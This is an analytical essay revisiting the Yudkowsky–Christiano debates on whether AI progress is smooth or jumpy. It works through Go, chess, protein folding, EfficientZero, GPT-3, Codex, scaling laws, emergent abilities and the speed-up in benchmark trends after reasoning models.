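AlphaGo kept the search used by earlier Go programs and added neural networks, one of which was trained on 30 million positions from human games. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind's paper on the first match has twenty authors, and the version that played Fan ran on more than a thousand CPUs and 176 GPUs.

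AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017, after playing 29 million games against itself in 40 days. It ran on four of Google's AI chips during a game, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. Two months later DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a version that could play several games.

### Sixteen years of progress in five

Christiano started from Katja Grace's 2013 MIRI report on algorithmic progress, written before AlphaGo existed. She found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. (A stone is the head start that makes up for a difference of about one amateur rank.) On September 21, Christiano estimated that the AlphaGo version that beat Fan was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is roughly on trend. He thought the best humans were only one or two stones stronger than that version, so he did not see beating them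 as a big discontinuity.

He added that this understated the jump, because AlphaGo was a prototype that DeepMind was still improving quickly. He therefore looked at what he called AlphaZero, but his figures are for AlphaGo Zero, the subject of the 2017 DeepMind paper he linked. It was about eight stones stronger than the first AlphaGo, and after adjusting for computing power he estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule.

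Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit, so Christiano redid the calculation in Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). DeepMind counted 230 points, which means winning about 79 games in 100, as one stone. Christiano estimated that earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year and that the new system stood about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. At that rate, DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in 5 years, which put it 11 years ahead of schedule. If the earlier programs had gained 230 points a year, the jump would be about 14 years of progress, and DeepMind would have been 9 years ahead.

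The same arithmetic works for each version of AlphaGo. The ratings in the table below come from DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper. The other columns are based on a rating of about 1,900 points for the 2012 programs and an expected gain of 200 points a year.

| Version | Elo rating | Years of earlier progress since 2012 | Years that had passed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 3,144 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
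| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Measured this way, AlphaGo was already well ahead of the trend when it beat Lee. Christiano admitted that he had understated this part of the gap.

He then subtracted at least two years because DeepMind's programs used more hardware during play, and some more because ratings from self-play overstate differences between very strong programs. This lowered his estimate to seven to nine years ahead. In a later edit to the same message, he raised his best guess to "probably 10" and agreed that this was a lot bigger than the five he had started with.

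The hardware deduction is hard to estimate. Grace had found that faster computers accounted for about half of past progress in Go, so the trend already includes ordinary growth in computing power, and only what DeepMind used beyond that should be deducted. Christiano's two-year deduction also covers only the hardware used during games. DeepMind used far more computing power for training than any earlier Go project had, and Christiano gave no separate figure for that.

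His doubts about the ratings turned out to be well founded. He and Yudkowsky had agreed a week earlier that Elo becomes unreliable far above the human level, where a few versions of similar programs mostly play each other. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, an open program modeled on AlphaZero that plays better than any human. Ordinary amateurs could easily beat that opponent, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by exploiting a weakness in how KataGo plays. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is therefore evidence that it beat other versions of AlphaGo, but not that it was equally far ahead of every possible player.

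Even so, ten years is a big concession. When Yudkowsky and Christiano first argued about Go, on September 14, Christiano had guessed that a proper graph of progress in the game would look "completely fine." His later defense relied more on who had been working on Go than on the graph. He said that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when the best work in a field moves from an individual programmer to a large laboratory, and that he expected AI to be far past that stage by the time the stakes were high. He also granted that if AI's improvement of AI followed the pattern of AlphaZero, it would happen extremely fast.

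### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky's first objection was that someone might have tried different measures in hindsight until one made events look predictable. He asked why Christiano had used stones when Elo was the obvious measure, and what the history of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps. He also said he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player couldn't give Lee nine stones and win. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" only as a name for a certain difference in Elo, and that the graph he had relied on was older than AlphaGo. This answers the objection as far as the trend is concerned. But the report did not settle which programs to start from or how to convert stones to Elo, and those choices can move the answer by several years.

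Yudkowsky also felt, from his own sense of the game, that going from a strong amateur rank to the top professional rank in four years was a huge leap. He suspected that the 2012 programs had earned their amateur ranks under narrow conditions, such as games with tight time limits, which would mean that the real starting point was lower and the jump larger.

Yudkowsky's best reply was that he did not remember anyone in AI publicly predicting, a year before AlphaGo, that programs would beat strong professionals that year and the world champion the next. The record mostly supports him. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that a win over a top professional was about ten years away. Christiano thought that one expert's really bad forecast, picked out by DeepMind's marketing, should not count for much.

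Christiano pointed to a public warning of AlphaGo. In December 2014, Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver posted a paper about a neural network trained to predict expert Go players' moves. It predicted the expert's move 55 percent of the time. Without any search, it beat the traditional program GnuGo in 97 percent of games and matched a strong search program that looked at a million positions per move. Huang and Silver were at DeepMind and went on to lead the work on AlphaGo. Readers of the paper could see that adding such a network to a search would probably produce a much stronger program. Christiano said people had discussed this extensively at the time, and that AlphaGo was "quite easy to see coming."

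Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had publicly predicted AlphaGo. Christiano suggested searching for his old comments about Go on LessWrong, but the conversation moved on before he reported finding any. Yudkowsky said that such a prediction would have impressed him and persuaded him that AI was more regular than it looked to someone who read fewer conference papers.

He also recalled, without giving a source, that superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo about a 20 percent chance against Lee. He had not disagreed with them at the time, though he grew nervous as the match approached and advised a friend to buy out of a bet. So the result surprised Yudkowsky too. Still, an event with a 20 percent chance is not very strange when it happens. AlphaGo's win would have shifted the odds by only a factor of four toward someone who had said 80 percent,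 and nobody in the conversation claimed to have said that.

Yudkowsky was most shocked by the news that the first AlphaGo had beaten a professional. AlphaGo Zero surprised him less, even though it may have been the greater achievement.

### What happened in chess

Chess is a useful comparison because many more people had worked on it. Before looking at any data, Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he thought a graph of chess programs would look like. Yudkowsky guessed it would show a small rise in the slope around Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, then a leveling off, then another jump with DeepMind's programs. He added that he had no strong opinion and could not remember anyone saying that the chess trend was breaking upward.

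Christiano then linked to the ratings that the Swedish Chess Computer Association has kept for decades. He thought the last entry probably reflected the first version of a program that used a neural network to judge positions. He wanted one more data point, from after programmers had refined such networks, before saying what difference they had made.

AlphaZero's lead in chess can be roughly estimated from its first published match against Stockfish, the leading program, in which it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. A score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Grace had found that chess programs gained about 50 points a year, so AlphaZero's lead equaled about two years of progress, while AlphaGo Zero's gain in Go equaled sixteen. Christiano would expect this difference, because programmers had already made most of the easy improvements in chess.

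Stockfish's supporters complained that DeepMind had made it play on unfavorable settings. If so, DeepMind's true lead was even smaller. But strong chess players draw so often that even a much better program can't gain many points, and Yudkowsky remarked that DeepMind was trying for a simpler, more general method in a game already "solved to the point of being uninteresting." A modest gain at the top of chess therefore doesn't prove that the method was only modestly better.

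### AlphaFold 2

Determining a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. CASP, the contest that AlphaFold 2 won, has tested methods of predicting protein shapes every two years since 1994. The organizers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet published, and teams submit predictions. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and measures roughly what share of the amino acids a prediction places close to their true positions.

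From 2006 to 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins stayed around 40 or below. In 2018, at CASP13, the first AlphaFold scored just under 60. In 2020, at CASP14, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 over all the proteins in the contest. The organizers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with results from experimental methods.

These scores are a clearer trend break than anything in Go. Extending the flat line of 2006 to 2016 gives a prediction of about 40 for 2020, and a new line through the 2016 and 2018 results gives a little under 80. Christiano's method of counting the years ahead of schedule doesn't work here, because a flat line never reaches 87. AlphaFold 2 also didn't need an enormous budget. Its 2021 paper has 34 authors, and they trained the final system in about eleven days on 128 chip cores, with a small fraction of the computation used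 for GPT-3.

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaFold 2 had "many secret sauces all combined in one place." He supposed that each part had a precedent somewhere in AI research, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them without an example to follow. AlphaFold 2 used a version of the attention mechanism found in language models, compared each protein with related sequences from other species, and learned from about 170,000 known structures that biologists had deposited in a public archive over decades. Other teams could use all of this. Seven months after the contest, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, guided by DeepMind's outline of its method, published a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind did have a lead in combining the parts, but it was short once others knew that it could be done.

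Christiano said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was "pretty small." He would not be surprised by even a tenfold return in a hand-picked case, so AlphaFold 2 is evidence against his view only if it is worth much more than ten times what DeepMind spent. Neither man had figures for either amount.

His guess about AlphaFold 2's value to science was too low. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Its economic value is harder to judge, since new drugs take many years to reach patients. Yudkowsky had said that it had hardly affected the real world, because drug approval takes much longer than design. He asked Christiano whether it already fulfilled his prediction that weird prototypes would jump to a giant impact, or failed to because it had not doubled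 the economy.

Protein folding was also less neglected than Go, which makes AlphaFold 2 the harder case for Christiano. About a hundred teams entered the 2020 contest, most of them small academic groups, though Microsoft and Tencent also took part. Christiano could still argue that few of the teams resembled DeepMind's, but that argument depends heavily on how one defines the field. A reader of a later conversation in the series pointed out that one can nearly always call a breakthrough's field uncrowded by defining it narrowly enough. For example, few large teams of deep-learning engineers were working on protein structure prediction, even though structural biology is crowded. Christiano replied in the comments that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important areas people notice it before it takes over. Protein folding only partly fits this description,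 because many groups were already using neural networks by 2018, but nobody saw an earlier, weaker version of AlphaFold 2.

### EfficientZero

On November 3, Yudkowsky brought Christiano a new result that struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. They argued about it that day and the next, and came back to it at the end of the month.

EfficientZero, built by five researchers mostly at Tsinghua University and Berkeley, learned each of a set of Atari games from about two hours of play. It was based on DeepMind's MuZero, which predicts rewards, good moves and the likely outcome, and learns from the errors in those predictions. EfficientZero also predicted its own internal summary of the next screen and compared it with the summary of the real one. This gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step instead of a few. Barnes found the idea so obvious that she wondered why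 DeepMind had not already tried it.

The researchers reported an average score 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky said this figure meant little and that it was more useful to ask how much more play the older method would need to reach the same level. Christiano agreed that this was the right measure. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much play.

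Christiano guessed that the algorithms had improved about fourfold two years earlier and about twofold the year before, so he did not find another fourfold gain mind-blowing. He suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold, which he allowed would make it "at least possibly surprising." He also looked at each game separately, counting a clear break if the gain was more than 30 percent and more than 50 percent faster than the previous step. Eight games roughly met this standard. But MuZero had not been the best method on this test even when it came out. A smaller academic group held the record with a program called SPR, which predicted the future much as EfficientZero did but had no search. He argued that simply combining SPR with MuZero's search would have beaten the record.

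Christiano thought his surprise should depend on what DeepMind had done. If its researchers had made a similar effort at learning from so little play and had failed, he would have given a new project only a 10 to 20 percent chance of large progress. Ngo asked why DeepMind would have left the gain to others when it cared about Atari and about learning from less data. Christiano did not find learning these games in two hours a very interesting test, and he put the chance that DeepMind felt the same at about 50 percent. Shah, who worked there, was pretty confident that at least some of his colleagues disagreed, and speculated that the change might hurt performance in board games. Christiano accepted that some people at DeepMind cared, but said this did not show how large their effort had been.

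Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view assumed that the research leading to AGI must lie in the mainstream, where many people are already making money. Christiano said it depended on something like this. When the two compared fields by how crowded they were, Christiano put Atari learning at the bottom and the language models of 2021 much higher, and he expected anything close to AGI to be far more crowded than either. He said he would be really surprised if EfficientZero turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

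On October 19, Yudkowsky had posted a graph of steady improvement on AI benchmarks as slight evidence for Christiano's view. He made the good point that if EfficientZero didn't count because nobody made money from Atari, then most of that graph didn't count either. Christiano replied only that most things people work hard on improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance.

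By November 27 Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that nobody knew how large the gain was. Branwen had estimated it by extending a line on a graph, and nobody had checked the estimate by training the older program for longer. Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won a point, and Christiano agreed that it was reasonable to raise such cases without staking much on them. Later work has made EfficientZero look less exceptional. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached about the same level on the same games with a larger network and no search. Robotics has relied mainly on imitating human demonstrations and practicing in simulation rather than on EfficientZero.

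### Choosing the measure beforehand

Most of these arguments started because people chose the measure after seeing the result. Grace had seen the effect of this in programs that solve logic puzzles, where surveys that tested old and new programs on problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress than the regular competitions did. A fair test of a jump would therefore need a benchmark and a way of drawing the trend that everyone had accepted beforehand, along with a rule such as Christiano's 50 percent.

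Judging whether AlphaGo broke the trend also requires adjusting for money and computing power. Christiano wanted to plot Elo against research spending as well as time, and thought the key to predicting AlphaGo Zero was how progress changes when a large team takes over from one programmer. If progress is smooth against spending, the jump came from the money. Yudkowsky said that even if Go did progress smoothly against spending and DeepMind's money caused the sudden rise, Christiano would still have to argue that everyone would already be spending all they could on AGI, so nobody could cause a similar jump by spending more.

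A single jump would not settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected some jumps and differed over how many there would be and how large. Yudkowsky said that if progress is jerky, Christiano will still look right in most weeks, and Yudkowsky will make up for it with a larger win once every year or two. Scoring that fairly would require listing a set of trends and following all of them for several years, including the ones without jumps.

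## Whether GPT-3 and Codex were smooth progress or a surprise

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated progress in Go, they had to choose a measure before they could argue about the trend. Language models had an obvious measure, prediction error, and GPT-3's error was close to what anyone would have predicted by extending the curve. Yudkowsky didn't dispute this, but he doubted that the curve had much to do with what people wanted to know about AI.

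### What the loss curve measures

A language model's loss on one token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is therefore close to zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. Researchers average it over text the model was not trained on.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that each doubling in size multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They saw no sign of the trend flattening among the largest models, though they noted that it must flatten eventually, since text is never fully predictable. Their formula gives a loss of about 2.3 for a model the size of GPT-2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10 percent for the right token, and 1.6 for one the size of GPT-3, which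 corresponds to 20 percent. The real GPT-3 probably did a little worse, because OpenAI did not train it for as long as the formula assumes.

No one could tell from those two numbers that GPT-3 would pick up new tasks from a few examples and GPT-2 mostly would not. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky said that many abilities seemed to "simultaneously click" for GPT-3. A week later he asked Christiano how he would measure the progress between the two models, and whether the measure would capture the change people said they felt. Christiano wanted to discuss a particular application instead. He also pointed out that GPT-3 was a hundred times more expensive, which is a lot to spend on one step, and that it was still really dumb.

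### From loss to usefulness

The argument continued in the comments after MIRI published the logs. One reader posted a graph of results on the Penn Treebank, a standard test made of newspaper text, which showed GPT-3 ahead of the trend by only one or two years of ordinary progress. Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its score on that test. Someone with the curve could predict the cost of the next drop in loss, he argued, but not the loss at which a model could break into computers or begin to learn from examples, or how much money the next drop would bring in. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that people want to know when humans will land on the moon, not whether human brain sizes stayed on trend.

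Branwen had made a similar argument in his essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, where he wrote that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens, since nobody had predicted what GPT-3 could learn from its prompt. He understood the technology better than most people, but he misjudged how they would respond to it, as he also thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organizations' research plans, let alone start an arms race.

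Christiano answered that people forecast from loss and also by plotting scores on the tasks they care about, and he offered to predict any of those scores. GPT-3 had not surprised him much. He found it interesting that the trends had continued when pessimists, on weak arguments, had expected them to break.

Some evidence suggested that benchmark scores follow trends of this kind. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post, compared the loss of GPT-3 models of different sizes with their scores on the benchmarks OpenAI had reported. Most scores rose roughly linearly as the loss fell, and at similar rates. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling the letters of words, and a set of reasoning questions that people had written to fool language models. A commenter added that human ratings of a Google chatbot had also risen almost linearly as its loss fell. But OpenAI had chosen benchmarks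 of about the right difficulty for the models of the time, which makes regular improvement more likely, and the comparison left out any ability that nobody had yet thought to test.

Forecasters had two relations to extrapolate. The relation between model size and loss was close to a law. The relation between loss and usefulness was regular for many tasks but broke down for a few, and nobody knew beforehand which ones. Christiano could use these relations to make good forecasts on most benchmarks, as he claimed, but they were less help to someone worried about a particular dangerous ability.

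Yudkowsky credited one person, Dario Amodei, with predicting GPT-3. Amodei led research at OpenAI and co-wrote the scaling-law paper. When Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view, Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for Amodei's, which seemed close to Christiano's. But he would not credit Christiano with a prediction that Christiano had not made publicly.

### Transformers against LSTMs

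The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, was the strongest candidate for a large recent innovation in AI. The LSTM, the older network it replaced in language work, reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. A transformer uses attention to draw directly on every earlier token in its window of text. On September 21 Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he had seen a graph of how LSTMs and transformers improve with size, and pointed him to figure 7 of the scaling-law paper.

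Kaplan and colleagues had trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, with the same 1,024-token window. LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size on tokens early in the window, but worse on later tokens.

Christiano thought that an LSTM given the kind of small fixes that transformers keep receiving would lag by only about a factor of three. He guessed that careful initialization and normalization would let it keep up for longer than the graph showed. If so, even an innovation as celebrated as the transformer was worth no more than a modest increase in computing power and would hardly show on a graph of progress. Yudkowsky asked whether the two curves converged at a large enough scale. After looking, he said he would rather not hint at which innovations were qualitative and which were more of the same, because he did not want anyone to find the important one. His reason is understandable,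 but his refusal left readers with no way to check his judgment.

The factor of three was Christiano's estimate. The average loss does not show that the transformer pulled ahead on later tokens, where a model has to use what it has already read. GPT-3 relies on the same skill when it learns a task from examples in the user's text, which favors Yudkowsky. Christiano had himself said a week earlier that transformers came before people were testing models on the tasks where transformers help a lot. Yudkowsky had replied that the technology that ends the world might also begin without a big jump on existing tests, and then scale much faster on tasks that few people were working on.

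*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later returned to the comparison. It trained an LSTM using a strong recipe from before the transformer, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer with four components restored from early designs. To check that the LSTM was not handicapped, it also tested a two-layer version, which did worse than the one-layer version at every scale. The transformer's loss fell faster with computing power than the LSTM's did, and the newer components made little difference to this rate.

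If the slopes differ, no single factor describes the gap. Suppose an LSTM needs three times as much computing power to match a certain transformer, and the transformer's exponent is a quarter larger. If that transformer were then trained with a thousand times more computing power, the LSTM would need about seventeen times as much as the transformer to match it. Christiano's factor of three was therefore too small for the models that came later. He was still right that the transformer would not have caused a visible jump when it appeared, because the gap starts small and widens with scale. The finding about newer components also supports his claim that most changes since then have been routine.

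### Codex

Yudkowsky said on September 14 that Codex had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. He expected some imitators, and jumps in its ability over the following years. Christiano asked why Yudkowsky thought the level was high. He said that these models get better continuously as they grow, and that the first demonstration was weak enough to be almost useless.

Yudkowsky said that the next-best coding assistant had not been useful. Christiano replied that Codex still wasn't useful. Yudkowsky had not tried it, but he had seen programmers online who seemed to find it useful, and he doubted that any earlier product could have written an asteroids game, even in an equally rigged demonstration. Christiano agreed that Codex was "unquestionably a radically better tech demo."

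The best numbers from the time come from OpenAI's own report, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which tested models on 164 short programming problems written for the purpose and ran each answer to check it. Codex solved 28.8 percent at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. The progress was less sudden than those two results make it look. GPT-J, a smaller open model that volunteers had already published, solved 11.4 percent, about halfway between them. It had been trained on a mixture of text and code, and Codex was a GPT model with further training on public code, so the jump came mostly from a change in the training text.

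Christiano's "not useful" soon looked too harsh, since programmers paid for Copilot, an assistant based on Codex, when GitHub began charging for it in June 2022. More broadly, he forecast a series of crappy coding assistants, each slightly less crappy than the last, that would speed up programming very significantly before the end. That fairly describes the next few years, and the assistants also brought in revenue.

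Part of the disagreement depended on whether progress was viewed from inside or outside a lab. Yudkowsky specified that by "previous" he meant previously deployed systems, leaving out prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something." A lab's staff see many versions of a model in a year, while customers and governments see one or two. Progress can therefore look smooth to the staff but abrupt to the people outside, who would need the warning.

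### "Stack more layers" or a core of generality

On the evening of September 21, after he and Yudkowsky had spent several hours failing to find a bet, Christiano said that the biggest difference between their views might be that he didn't feel there was a "core of generality" that GPT-3 was missing. He agreed that GPT-3 didn't really get what was going on. He expected this weakness to go away gradually, so that models would come to seem like a rather dumb person and then improve from there. Yudkowsky also expected it to go away before the end, but only after a big architectural innovation.

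Researchers jokingly call the alternative "stack more layers," meaning making the same kind of network bigger and training it on more data. Nobody in the conversation took this literally. Christiano allowed for routine fixes and also for a different training objective, because he thought the probability of the next token was too noisy a signal to learn from. He explained in a later comment that as a model improves, more of its remaining error comes from the unpredictability of language itself, and this noise eventually outweighs whatever the model could still learn. With those allowances, he expected that GPT-5 would improve itself to superintelligence if someone asked it to, but that it would take a long time.

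Yudkowsky predicted that "GPT-6 or its kin" might convince someone in an hour's conversation that it was smart, though more by fooling people than by being smart. He expected it to have at least one major architectural difference from GPT-3, bigger than a different normalization method. He said GPT-5 would need a change bigger than the whole jump from GPT-1 to GPT-3 to "start-to-awaken," one that let it do a different kind of thing. He gave the change from the original AlphaGo to AlphaZero as an example of new components.

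Yudkowsky also offered an early sign. If GPT systems stopped improving much without an architectural innovation, he would take it as evidence that humans differ from their common ancestor with chimpanzees in more than brain size. Christiano called "any" innovation a silly bar, since the normalization had already changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't count that as an architectural innovation, but did count transformers. Christiano then named some possible changes to find out where Yudkowsky drew the line, and Yudkowsky graded them.

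| Change | Yudkowsky's grade | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Different normalization | Not an architectural innovation | Routine |
| Replacing attention with a database lookup over a much longer text | Borderline; a "game-changer" if the window grows a hundredfold | Windows grew about five-hundredfold by 2024, by other means |
| Layers that solve an optimization problem or simulate a differential equation | Big | Not standard in leading open models |
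| Carrying internal state from one stretch of text to the next and sharing parameters across layers | Not large compared with Transformer-XL, which already carried the state | Not standard in leading open models |
| Random choices inside the network, with training that reinforces the ones that pay off | Sounds large, if he had understood it correctly | Reasoning models do something similar with written text |
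| Mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network | Tempted to call it small | Standard in many large open models |

The grades were harder to use than they look. Yudkowsky called Transformer-XL a large change without a large effect. He did not expect the database lookup to work, because it did not address what he saw as the limits. Christiano counted the changes and said that, by these definitions, big ones were arriving more than once a year. Yudkowsky replied that it was easy to find a big change to try, and much harder to find one that worked. He said dinosaurs had not taken off because a big change brings a small improvement much more often than a big one.

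Kaplan and colleagues had already found that transformers that reuse their parameters perform slightly better for their size but need more computation per parameter. Christiano expected most new designs to offer modest trade-offs of this sort.

Christiano then proposed a better test, which looked at a design's effect instead of the design itself. He asked whether powerful models would stay roughly on the trend of the scaling laws, with new ideas keeping them there or cutting the computing power needed by a factor of ten to a hundred, or whether they would be radically better or improve much faster with scale. He said this felt like the most fundamental question. Yudkowsky did not give a prediction that could be scored. He said he was up against every trick anybody might try, and the one that worked would be one he had underestimated. He admitted that if someone had described transformers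 to him before they were tried, he would not have expected them to be a huge deal, and Christiano said nobody could have.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023 researchers debated the same question in technical papers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected abilities that larger models had and small ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

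Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent as it grows. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. A researcher who gives no credit for partly correct answers will see almost no progress and then a leap. When they gave credit for answers that were close, the curves became smooth. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

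This supported Christiano's view, because it meant that researchers with a finer measure could see many abilities coming. But an answer with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run, so the all-or-nothing score is often closer to what users care about. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) later reported some abrupt changes that do not come from the scoring. On some tasks, they found, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain threshold, even under a continuous measure. Researchers can measure the threshold once models have crossed it, but they cannot predict it from the loss curve alone, as Branwen had complained.

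GPT-4, which had appeared in the meantime, was better evidence for scaling than any paper. In March 2023, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that stacking more layers had gone further than he expected. He did not say he had given up the idea of a missing core, but he had been wrong about how much models could do without it.

### The pace since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for building one the following January. The developers start with an ordinary language model, give it problems whose answers a computer can check, and let it write many attempts at each. They adjust the parameters to make the kinds of text that led to right answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, the same general approach that AlphaGo Zero used in Go. During training, DeepSeek's model learned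 to write at length, check its work and go back when something had gone wrong, and its score on a mathematics contest rose from about 16 percent to over 70.

Epoch AI, a research institute, has tracked whether progress sped up by combining results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The best score has kept rising at close to that rate since.

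At the old pace of about 8 points a year, the index would have risen from GPT-4's level to Astra's in the spring of 2028. By the rough method Christiano used for Go, that puts Astra a little under two years ahead of the trend. This is a real trend break, but it is much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, which was ten years ahead, and it built up over more than two years instead of arriving with one model.

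METR, a nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded after the conversations, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of about three and a half minutes and GPT-5 one of about three and a half hours. The horizon had doubled roughly every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The later figures are less certain. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, and in May the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by the spring.

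These figures support Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's in one respect. Both measures rose steadily for years, and a forecaster who extended them in 2025 would have predicted 2026 well. But a forecaster who extended them in early 2024 would have predicted progress that was too slow, because the slope then steepened. That change is consistent with Yudkowsky's statement that trends might hold or break, though he had not said which trend would break or when.

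The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole change to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, about five months before o1, and companies were spending much more on computing power in the same years. Other changes in training and in the tools models use probably contributed too.

### What kind of change reasoning models are

Christiano could say that this is the changed objective he allowed for. DeepSeek's reasoning model has the same design as the language model it began as, a transformer with a mixture of experts, which Yudkowsky had been tempted to call a small change. DeepSeek changed the goal of training from predicting the next token of human text to getting the right answer. In his November 2021 comments on the published logs, Christiano also forecast that powerful systems would learn mostly by imitating human behavior over short stretches, and then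 from much smaller amounts of feedback on longer tasks. That is close to how developers made the first reasoning models, and he wrote it almost three years before o1.

Reasoning models give Yudkowsky a better answer than one might expect, and they resemble an example that came from Christiano. Christiano suggested a network that makes random choices as it computes and learns from the ones that work, and Yudkowsky said that sounded like a large change. A reasoning model chooses each token of its written thoughts partly at random, and its developers reinforce the choices that end well. This isn't quite what Christiano described, because the thoughts are ordinary text rather than hidden steps inside the network. But Yudkowsky had asked for a change that let a system do a different thing, and reasoning models can work on a problem for a long time and correct themselves, which GPT-3 could hardly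 do.

He could also point out that laboratories turned to reinforcement learning when stacking more layers had become less rewarding. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far, and it did worse on difficult math and science questions than o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. This resembles the saturation he had named as a sign. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who reported a slowdown in late 2024 rarely said whether the loss curve had bent or customers were just less impressed by the next step along it. Only a bend in the curve would show that the scaling law had failed, and no laboratory published one.

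Christiano's 2021 wording has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano said the objective might have to change, while Yudkowsky named the architecture, which is still recognizably the transformer in the models that outsiders can inspect. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the company can check Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT-6 directly. Christiano's test of effect gives a less clear result. Progress became nearly twice as fast, so the new ideas did more than keep models on the old trend. But nobody has established how much computing power the new training is worth across the whole range of tasks, so it is unclear whether it falls within the factor of ten to a hundred that he allowed.

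Christiano's prediction about GPT-5 did not come true in any obvious sense. GPT-5 completed three-and-a-half-hour tasks only half the time, and a system that improves itself without help must get through thousands of such tasks and notice its own failures. But the name GPT-5 is a poor guide to what Christiano meant, because he was speaking of models that grow by a similar factor with each generation, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Yudkowsky had foreseen a similar difficulty with his own prediction. He said the question was hard to bet on because any innovation that came along would end up in GPT-5, whether or not it made a deep difference.

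## Whether there is a threshold beyond which AI progress runs away

Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 lacked a core of generality because he thought our ancestors had acquired one. Natural selection shaped their brains for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other. People later used much the same brains to build nuclear power plants, which required physics, chemistry and metallurgy that their ancestors never needed. If AI can take a similar step, years of gradual improvement before it are a poor guide to what comes after.

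### What evolution found

Christiano had argued that the leap from ape to human happened because evolution, unlike engineers, was not selecting for usefulness. In November he added that AI will be good at science with far fewer resources than chimpanzees or humans needed.

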